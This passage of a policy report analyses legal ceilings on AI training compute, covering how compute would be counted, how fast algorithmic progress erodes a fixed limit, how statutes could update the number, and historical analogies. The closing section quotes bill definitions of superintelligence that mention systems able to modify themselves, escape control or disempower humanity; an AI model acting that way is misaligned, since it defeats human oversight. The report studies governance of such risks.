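The European Commission excludes the teacher's training, so the total starts at 9 × 10^24 and the student is lawful if nothing else adds more than 10^24. But the cost of running the teacher to write the student's data does count, unless the data is public. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so this teacher uses 2 × 10^12 operations per token. It can therefore write 500 billion tokens before the student reaches the limit:

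10^24 ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^11 tokens

That is about a thirtieth of the student's training text. The Commission counts rejected drafts too, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps only the best ten, all 100 use up the allowance. If the teacher generated all 15 trillion tokens, running it would take 3 × 10^25 operations, and the student would be unlawful under the Commission's rule as well.

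Read literally, the exception for public data would then let the developer publish the 15 trillion tokens, exclude the compute used to generate them and bring the total back to 9 × 10^24. The Commission made the exception because nobody can reliably tell public synthetic data from other public data. This loophole does limited harm in a reporting rule, since the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk when its compute is below the threshold, but a pure compute ceiling has no such fallback.

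Aguirre's rule closes the gap but is hard to apply. A developer that buys data from a closed model may not be able to find out how much compute was used to train that model. The web now contains a lot of chatbot-written text, and a strict reading would add those chatbots' training compute to the total for every new model that learns from it. A teacher model's full 10^26 operations would also count towards each student model's total, whether the teacher wrote all of the student's data or a single page. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to convert a helper model's contribution into a fair share of its training compute.

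New York tried a simpler rule. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 covered any model distilled from a model above the act's thresholds for compute and cost. California's SB 53 does not address distillation, and New York's later amendments brought its act closer to California's wording. A similar bill in Arizona has the same distillation test. For a ceiling, this test looks more workable than either set of counting rules, because officials need to know only whether the original model exceeded the thresholds. The statute would still have to define distillation narrowly enough to exclude models whose training data merely included chatbot text from the web.

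### Modified, merged and shared models

When one company fine-tunes another's model and their combined compute passes the ceiling, it can be unclear which of them broke the law. The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as its new provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above a ceiling of 10^25. But the first company stayed under the limit, and the second added only 31% of the original compute, too little to make it the provider. To cover such cases, the law would need to hold whoever trains the model last responsible for the total.

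That stricter rule would prohibit even small changes to some existing models. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 405B on Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of the work, which taught the model to give answers people prefer, took about 5 × 10^20 operations. Meta's cluster could do that in under a minute and a half. Under a ceiling of 10^25 operations that counted the original model's training, this stage would be unlawful, although anyone can already download the original model. Legislators could exempt small changes to existing models, but refinements that need little compute, like the one on the mathematics test, would then fall outside the ceiling.

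Merging combines the parameters of several models into one. The European Commission adds up the compute used to train all of them. Erben and colleagues would do the same but count any shared base model only once. If two models each add 2 × 10^24 operations to a shared base of 6 × 10^24, the merged model counts as 10^25 rather than 1.6 × 10^25. They suggest a more lenient rule for finished models combined as "experts" within a larger one, where only the largest expert would count. Ten models trained with 10^25 operations each would then count as 10^25 in total. They acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way, and a ceiling would give developers a strong reason to do so.

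Both sets of rules attach the compute total to the model, so splitting a training run between data centres doesn't change it. When companies share a run, it is harder to know the total and to assign blame. If a consortium has a model built, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it decides case by case and may choose the consortium instead. A criminal prohibition could hardly leave liability to be decided that way, since each member might see only its own share of the work.

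### Precision and measurement error

Chips can work with numbers of different precision, and halving the precision typically doubles the operations they perform each second. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues support this because, for the same number of operations, higher precision makes a model only marginally better.

Very low precision is harder to handle. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler binary operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that for these models, the multiplier in the usual compute formula might fall from 6 to 0.16. But they derive that figure from energy use, not from the number of operations, so it would be a poor basis for a legal count. A ceiling that counted only floating-point operations, as the EU's threshold does, would also encourage developers to switch to integer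 arithmetic.

Even with the rules settled, the total is an estimate. Erben and colleagues compared the usual formula with estimates from chips and running time on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. At that ratio, a run could come to 8 × 10^24 operations by one method and 1.12 × 10^25 by the other, on opposite sides of a 10^25 ceiling. The study proposes taking the geometric mean of the two, about 9.5 × 10^24 in this example. It also prefers chip records as the main evidence. Those records show how much computing took place but not what it was for, so they become less useful to an inspector with every activity that a statute excludes.

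The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. The student model in the distillation example, reported at 9 × 10^24, could therefore have taken as much as 1.17 × 10^25. That margin is tolerable for a reporting duty, but legislators setting a ceiling must decide who bears the risk of error. If developers bear it, a cautious one will stop at an estimate of about 7.7 × 10^24, almost a quarter below the statutory limit of 10^25. If the state bears it, prosecutors would have to prove an excess larger than the margin of error, and developers could train somewhat beyond the limit with little fear of conviction.

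## How quickly does better software erode a fixed ceiling?

Better software can undermine a ceiling far more than a 30% measurement error can. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a limit that prevents developers from reaching some level of capability when the law passes may allow it a few years later.

### Effective compute and the erosion formula

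Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Better model designs, training methods and data all improve it. Effective compute combines these gains with the raw count of operations:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year

OpenAI has compared accounting for efficiency gains to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. If efficiency triples every year, 10^25 operations will achieve as much two years after a law passes as 9 × 10^25 did when it passed, so the effective ceiling rises ninefold without an amendment.

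The same reasoning gives the time a ceiling can keep an ability out of reach. Let C* be the compute that the ability needs today, L the ceiling, and a the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years, the ability needs C*/a^t operations. Developers can lawfully reach it once that figure has fallen to L:

t = ln(C*/L) / ln(a)

Suppose the ability needs 5 × 10^26 operations, about as many as the largest training runs of 2025 used. To reach it under a ceiling of 10^25, developers would have to make training 50 times as efficient. The table shows how many years that takes at four rates of progress, and how long it takes under a higher and a lower ceiling.

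| Yearly gain (a) | Ceiling of 10^26 | Ceiling of 10^25 | Ceiling of 10^24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 1.5 years | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 0.9 years | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 times | 0.6 years | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | 0.4 years | just under 1 year | 1.5 years |

Lowering the ceiling tenfold adds about two years of delay if software efficiency triples each year, but less than seven months if it increases 60-fold each year. At the fastest rates, even the strictest published proposals would delay the ability by only a year and a half.

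The formula assumes that research continues at its old pace after the ceiling takes effect and that better software cuts the compute requirement by the same factor at every scale of training. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the value of a would be uncertain even if they held.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The figure of three times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law to more than 200 evaluations of older language models, from 2012 to 2023. In this scaling law, each year of progress has the same effect as making the model larger and giving it more data. The study found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, which other researchers usually round to three.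 The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the later refinement that has produced much of the recent progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked with newer models and a wider range of abilities. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) and fitted them to a single scale of capability, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

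C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b represents the quality of the software. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

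e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The weakest part of the estimate is k, which depends on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50, and at 1 the ceiling would never erode. Tracking the models with the most efficient software, instead of the most capable models, raises the central estimate to a factor of 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

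Ho and his co-authors also estimate that if training compute stayed constant, better software alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. Progress under a compute freeze would then continue at slightly more than half its recent pace, although the estimate's range of 0.1 to 0.5 units means the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to about nine-tenths.

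*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimates. Scher helped draft the proposed treaty with a limit of 10^24, and MIRI published his analysis. For each of a dozen levels on an index of ten benchmarks, he identified the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least training compute, then fitted a line to those records. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and an average using his own subjective weights was nearly 60. The factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000. Scher's own overall estimate is lower than the headline number, at a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

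Two Chinese models illustrate why the rate might be this high. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model writes many more words before it answers, so some of the computation has moved from training to use.

A commenter on Scher's post objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models that had used a lot of compute inefficiently. Scher removed both, and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, the commenter agreed that 3× a year was too low for this kind of progress.

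Although the two had argued at length, they also made similar predictions, which anyone with good compute estimates can now check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 a model would reach about the same score with 1.9 × 10^23, a twentieth as much. His critic predicted 3 × 10^23.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence. His best guess is that software improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. At 10-fold a year, the 50-fold gap closes in 1.7 years. Ho also concedes a serious weakness in his 2024 study, which assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill had argued that without this assumption the growth rate might be up to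 nine times slower.

### Catching up with a known result

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 arises because researchers measured two kinds of progress. Scher measures how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less compute. The main estimates by Ho and his co-authors come closer to measuring how far improved software advances the most capable models.

Catching up is probably easier because developers know that the result is possible, may know how someone achieved it, and can distil the old model. Ho and his co-authors excluded the distilled models they could identify, but Scher kept them because developers will normally use existing models to build new ones.

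The rate that applies to a ceiling depends on whether anyone has already built the system. If a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations existed before the ban, or if a foreign company later releases one, domestic developers can try to match it. Scher's rates suggest that a ceiling of 10^25 operations would keep that model's abilities out of their reach for about a year or a year and a half. A ban on distillation from large models would presumably lengthen that time.

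If nobody has built such a system, developers have nothing to copy, and C* is only a guess. OpenAI describes some research as a two-stage process in which a new capability typically takes a lot of compute at first and refined versions need less. It estimates that DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero matched its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, a year later with an eighth of the compute. A ceiling could forbid the compute-heavy first stage, which would leave developers with no result to reproduce using less compute.

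Estimates of software progress also depend on the test used. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made the gain look smaller, and a harder one would have made almost all the progress look algorithmic. Training data that resembles the test can also raise scores. According to Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Test scores can therefore rise faster than the abilities that concern a legislature.

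### Gains that grow with scale

Some of the measured progress may come from larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, these improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

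They then compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If that trend holds at 2023 compute levels, the transformer's advantage there is 352-fold. A better balance between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7. The gains the researchers could reconstruct total 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year, and these two changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

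If that is right, developers can appear to make steady progress by using an old invention at ever larger scales. A ceiling would stop that growth in scale, so the formula would overstate how fast the ceiling erodes. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure requires extrapolating across several orders of magnitude.

Two other projects measured progress at a small, roughly constant scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 operations. Efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year. Better data produced a 12-fold gain over the period, and better models a 3.7-fold gain.

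*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by a member of Gundlach's team, examines a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. It finds a gain of about 1.6 times a year with model size and data held constant, or 2.2 times with better data included.

| Source | Yearly gain | Time to close a 50-fold gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 times | 3.6 years |
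| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times (1 to 50) | 2.2 years (1 year to never) |
| Scher, measured | 16 to 60 times | 1.4 to just under 1 year |
| Scher, own estimate | 20 times (2 to 200) | 1.3 years (0.7 to 5.6) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) | 1.7 years (1 to 5.6) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 5.3 years |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 8.7 years |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6 times; 2.2 with data | 8.3 years; 5 years |

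The slow rates at the bottom are a poor forecast of progress under a ceiling, even though they come from similar conditions, in which compute did not grow. Patel and Han's largest runs used a millionth of the compute that a ceiling of 10^25 would allow. The two also did not test reinforcement learning, which they credit with many of the gains of the past two years.

### Would a ceiling slow the research itself?

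Gundlach and his co-authors think that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress because developers would lose the gains that come from applying known methods at larger scales. Developers might also fail to discover methods that help little, or even hurt, in small experiments. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as describing many innovations that look good at small scale but not at large scale.

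This argument about discovery is weaker when the ceiling is high. Under a limit of 10^25, researchers could still test a method at 10^25. They would miss methods that work only above that level, but nobody could lawfully use those methods anyway. Final training runs also account for a minority of research and development compute spending, according to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The counting rules discussed earlier leave out many discarded experiments, so a company could use its compute to run more of them.

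*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a model of the other limit, on putting good algorithms to use. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, so it can rise indefinitely while T stays fixed. In an extreme alternative, capability equals min(A, T) × T. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, after which further progress needs more compute. If a legal ceiling held T at L, capability would level off at L^2.

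The same work suggests a reason to doubt that outcome. Researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. Under a ceiling, they would have good reason to look for algorithms that work well below it. Entrants in the contest to train small language models cannot simply use a larger model, and they do find such improvements, recently at a faster pace. However, some of their tricks are unlikely to work at larger scales. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* expects compute shortages generally to push researchers towards minor adjustments of no lasting value.

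A leading company can evidently make a large advance without a larger training run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on refining a smaller model. Yet on the capability scale in the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a difference about as large as a typical year of frontier progress. But OpenAI could learn from GPT-4.5, which a low ceiling might have prevented it from building.

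Nobody has observed a long period of frontier research with constant compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so the effects of more compute are hard to separate from those of better algorithms. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that when compute growth slows, AI progress slows perhaps two or three years later. If software efficiency improved sixfold a year, a 50-fold gap would close within that lag.

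### When AI systems do part of the research

A ceiling on training does not stop companies from using existing models to research better algorithms, and there are signs that this help matters. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But this measures programming output, and more code does not necessarily make training more efficient.

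The larger concern is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software that makes them more capable. The loop's strength depends on the returns to research, measured by r, where doubling total research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress can accelerate when r is above 1. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho finds published estimates of r both above and below 1. These estimates would rise if past progress was faster than assumed, and fall if much of it actually came from larger training runs.

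Ho leans towards thinking compute would be a strong bottleneck, but he gives a roughly 15% chance of an extreme acceleration, such as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year, if AI systems take over the research. At that rate, developers would close the 50-fold gap in about four months.

Limits on data and coordination could slow such a loop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would delay the acceleration but not prevent it. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell suggests that the difficulty of dividing work among millions of automated researchers and recombining the results could also be a constraint. However, Ryan Greenblatt, cited by Patel and Han, observes that automated researchers could test many improvements in training data by experiment. These experiments can be small enough to stay well below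 any proposed ceiling.

In the formula, a compute ceiling sets only *L*. Lowering the rate, *a*, requires limits on the research itself, such as ControlAI's ban on AI systems that improve other AIs or the research restrictions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

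## How could a statute keep its ceiling up to date?

Legislators can lower a ceiling as software improves. They could decide when and by how much themselves, write a timetable or formula into the act, or leave the decision to an agency. They first need to settle what the ceiling is for, because some purposes require it to fall over time and others require it to rise.

### Which way the number should move

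Suppose the purpose is to hold capability where it stood on the day the act passed. The ceiling then has to fall as fast as algorithmic efficiency rises. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, the ceiling after t years is

L(t) = L(0) ÷ a^t

If training efficiency triples each year, a ceiling of 10^25 operations has to fall to about 4 × 10^22 after five years (10^25 ÷ 243). A trigger threshold that singles out the most advanced models has to rise, because the compute used to train those models has grown about fivefold a year.

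| Years after the act | Ceiling, if efficiency triples yearly | Ceiling, if efficiency rises tenfold yearly | Trigger that follows the frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 10^21 | 6.3 × 10^27 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 10^20 | 3.1 × 10^28 |

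Two laws that began with the same number would be about 760,000-fold apart after five years, even at the slower rate of software progress.

At the threefold rate, the ceiling falls below 10^23, the European Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, after a little over four years, and then into the range of academic and non-profit models. After five years, a single server with eight H100 processors, running at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, could exceed the ceiling in about five months. At the tenfold rate, a single H100 could exceed it in under three days.

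By then, inspectors could no longer concentrate on a few expensive clusters, so a compute ceiling would have lost much of its appeal to legislators. A legislature could stop lowering the ceiling at some floor, say 10^23, and accept that lawful models would become more capable from then on. The ceiling would reach that floor in about four years at the threefold rate and two years at the tenfold rate.

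A legislature could also choose to leave the ceiling unchanged. Developers would benefit from better software but not from larger training runs, so progress would slow but not stop.

A falling ceiling also creates a timing problem. At the threefold rate, a run of 5 × 10^24 operations would be lawful when the act took effect and unlawful about eight months later. Large runs take months, so the act would have to apply the ceiling in force when a run begins. It would also need a time limit for finishing the run, or developers could start under a higher ceiling and keep training after it falls.

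### Governance misspecification

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the legal research organisation LawAI, has a term for the problem with an outdated numerical ceiling. Governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule relies on a stand-in that fails to track what lawmakers wanted to control. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour, for example, is a stand-in for safe driving. It is overinclusive, because it forbids some safe driving, and underinclusive, because it permits some dangerous driving. Legislators accept both errors because drivers can follow the rule and police can enforce it.

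The errors can grow until the rule is useless. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, for example, was obsolete within six years. It required royalties on digital recording equipment, but its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. A court later held that the act did not cover an early MP3 player, which took its files from a hard drive.

Compute thresholds tend to become both too lax and too strict over time. Better algorithms let developers build dangerous models below the threshold, while cheaper computing brings more developers above it, including some whose models are harmless. LawAI's article cites an image-recognition task for which training a model cost $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

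*Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) argues that compute was always a poor proxy for AI risk, partly because small models can do harm in sensitive settings. This is a good objection to using compute as a general measure of risk, but it matters less for a ceiling aimed at superintelligence, which few people expect to come from today's small models.

LawAI's article recommends that legislators state a rule's purpose in its text, require periodic reviews and let agencies update the rule quickly. It concedes that agencies often treat compulsory reviews as a formality. The purpose clause matters most for a ceiling, because an official who knows only that the number is 10^25 cannot tell whether new evidence that training has become more efficient is a reason to lower or raise it.

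### Five designs

| Design | Who moves the number | How fast | Likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed figure | The legislature, by a new act | Often years | Nobody changes it |
| Schedule in the act | Nobody; the dates are set in advance | Automatic | The forecast is wrong |
| Formula tied to efficiency | Whoever measures efficiency | Each time the measurement is published | The measurement is wrong or manipulated |
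| Agency decision | The agency | Days to months | The agency yields to the companies it regulates |
| Agency proposal, legislature's approval | Both | As fast as the legislature votes | A needed change never gets a vote |

**A fixed figure** is the easiest to understand and the hardest for a company to change by lobbying officials. But as software improves, developers can train more capable models with the same compute, so the ceiling weakens until the legislature changes it. To reduce this problem, California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether definitions such as "frontier model" need updating, and to make recommendations. Only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure. The department's task is to keep the definition on models at the frontier, so it will probably recommend a higher figure.

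**A schedule** saves the legislature from voting again, and companies can plan around it. But the legislature has to predict software progress, and estimates vary widely. If it assumes a threefold gain each year and the true rate is tenfold, the ceiling will be about 410 times too high after five years. If it makes the opposite mistake, the ceiling will be too low by the same factor. A schedule can also raise the ceiling slightly every day after a conditional pause, which would avoid a sudden jump in capability.

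**A formula** would lower the ceiling by the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency instead of a forecast. Many countries adjust tax thresholds for inflation this way, which works because a statistical office publishes a price index by a settled method. Algorithmic efficiency has no such index. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at sixfold a year, within a range of 1 to 50. After two years, a ceiling of 10^25 would fall to 2.8 × 10^23 under the central estimate, stay at 10^25 at the low end of the range, and fall to 4 × 10^21 at the high end. A company charged with exceeding the limit would contest the estimate in court. Developers also hold much of the relevant evidence and could keep the measured gain down by not publishing their best methods.

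**An agency** can weigh evidence that no formula covers. President Biden's executive order used this design, since its figure of 10^26 applied only until the Commerce Department issued its own definition. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and wait 30 days after publishing the final version, but they can sometimes skip these steps. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia altered two of its chips to fall within the limits. A year later, as LawAI's article recounts, the department issued a rule covering the altered chips. The rule took effect in less than a week, but by then the sales had continued for months.

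The European Union gives this power to the European Commission. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when this is necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

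A legislature should not copy that wording into a ceiling. If a threshold reflects the state of the art, the Commission could reasonably raise it as the training runs of leading models grow. A ceiling with the same clause would rise too, and would then permit the training it was supposed to prevent.

**The legislature could approve each change**, as under S. 2938, a US Senate bill on testing advanced AI. The bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition by rule, but it would apply only if Congress approved it.

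Under S. 2938, the old definition stays if Congress does nothing, whereas a European delegated act takes effect unless someone objects. A ceiling could combine the two rules, with reductions taking effect unless the legislature blocked them and increases requiring a vote. That would protect the limit from gradual loosening, but it would also let an agency make lawful training an offence. How far Congress may delegate such a power is a constitutional question.

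### A line that moved: export limits on computers

The United States has tried to keep a legal limit on computing power up to date. From the early 1990s it required licences to export computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. It aimed to keep powerful machines from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. These limits applied to a machine's speed, not to a total number of operations, and a licence could permit exports above them.

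The Commerce Department set the threshold at 195 MTOPS in 1992, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), though LawAI's article gives 1991. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counts seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002. The table gives the level above which civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia needed a licence.

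| Date | Licence threshold in MTOPS |
| --- | --- |
| 1991 or 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Every revision raised the threshold, which increased nearly a thousandfold overall. Commercial computers were getting faster, foreign manufacturers sold comparable machines, and American companies complained that they were losing sales.

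Congress tried to slow the process in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces the provisions. An exporter had to notify the government before sending a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a listed country. If any of five senior officials objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could change the 2,000 figure only after reporting to Congress on whether other countries sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security.

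The new notification level could take effect only after a waiting period. *Senate Hearing 106-596* describes a period of 180 days, which the U.S. Congress shortened to 60 in October 2000. If a compute ceiling needed to fall, a 180-day wait would leave it too high by a factor of 1.7 at a threefold yearly gain, or 3.1 at a tenfold gain. A 60-day wait would reduce those factors to 1.2 and 1.5.

President Clinton announced the first increase under the act in July 1999, from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS, and Congress had until 23 January 2000 to review it, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. On 1 February 2000 his administration announced the next increase, to 12,500 MTOPS, which took effect on 14 August. Sixteen days later it announced another round of increases. The licence threshold was separate and not subject to the same waiting period, and GAO noted that the August 2000 increase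 to 28,000 MTOPS applied immediately.

The reports to Congress were a weak check. The last increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, began with a letter from a coalition of computer exporters. The administration's report named ten companies that would soon sell machines of that speed. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. The Commerce Department had not studied foreign availability because, its officials said, the industry had made its case informally. GAO also found little analysis of military uses and no adequate assessment of the effect on national security, although the act required both. It had criticised earlier reports for similar gaps.

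By then, government departments disagreed about whether the limit still worked. The State Department told GAO that effective control was impossible because buyers could link many permitted computers into a cluster. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster could not match a stand-alone high-performance machine. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that three outside reviews in 2000 and 2001 all recommended abandoning MTOPS.

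The number still had to rise for the controls to remain usable. New desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the original level of 2,000 would have covered ordinary office machines. The larger drafting mistake was letting the President change the number but not the unit. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but he kept them because the statute required it. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207 in May 2003.

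Regulators replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed in 2006, but a presidential memorandum in June 2017 still assigned the duty to report to Congress under the 1997 provisions. A compute ceiling would have the same problem if an agency could revise the 10^25 figure but not the counting rules, for instance when developers moved to integer arithmetic.

### A line that held: the 14-day limit on embryos

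British law forbids researchers to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the limit in 1984, and Parliament enacted it in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The act forbids the regulator to license research on an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the start of the body's basic layout. It treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, not counting time in a freezer. A researcher who exceeds the limit can face up to ten years in prison.

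Parliament rewrote much of the act in 2008 but kept the 14-day limit on studying embryos. Before then, ministers had used regulations, with Parliament's approval, to widen the purposes for which scientists could study embryos. They could not extend the limit that way because it is in the act itself.

For most of this time the limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Pressure to change the rule then grew. The British fertility regulator backed an extension to 28 days in 2024, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, has been reviewing the rule. For its *Public dialogue*, the council invited members of the public to consider different ways of governing embryo research.

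The two limits differed in what they measured and who opposed them. The embryo research limit counts days of development, and better laboratories do not make an embryo reach the primitive streak sooner. The export limit was set in computer speed, and a given speed lost its military significance as ordinary machines caught up. The export limit also reduced sales for an organised industry from the start, and that industry could lobby officials who had the power to raise the number, whereas supporters of a longer period for embryo research have to persuade Parliament to reopen a moral compromise.

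A compute ceiling in primary legislation would be as hard to amend as the 14-day limit on embryo research, but its unit would lose meaning as quickly as MTOPS did. It would also have powerful opponents from the start. When Parliament enacted the 14-day limit, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for more than about seven days, whereas the largest training runs of 2025 already used 50 times the compute that a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would allow.

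## How would a forbidden level of capability be written into law?

A capability ceiling does not loosen as algorithms improve, but it is harder to define than a limit on the number of computing operations. A statute has to specify whom a system would have to outperform to be forbidden, on how many tasks, and how that would be proved. American bills have answered these questions in several ways.

### Three definitions of superintelligence

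Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Sanders' office called it "forthcoming legislation" in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and defined artificial superintelligence in a one-page summary. The definition had changed by the time they unveiled the bill on 23 September. S. 2938, the testing bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, contains a third definition. The table breaks all three into parts, using the one-page summary, the sponsors' later description in the Orlando Advocate and the text of S. 2938 (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

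| Element | Summary of 3 September | Description of 23 September | S. 2938 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level compared with humans | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" | "match or exceed" |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" | "most domains or tasks" |
| Systems just short of the line | Covered if they can "easily be modified" | Not mentioned | Covered if they can "easily be modified" |
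| Power over humanity | "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | "destroy or disempower humanity" | No such test |
| Further conditions | None | None | Long autonomous operation; ability to modify itself and escape control |
| How the parts combine | Performance or power is enough | Performance or power is enough | All three characteristics required |

The summary of 3 September is probably based on S. 2938, an older bill with which it shares many phrases. It omits two of the bill's three conditions and replaces "most" with "a broad range", which makes the definition far wider. The later version restores "most" and raises the forbidden level from matching people to exceeding them.

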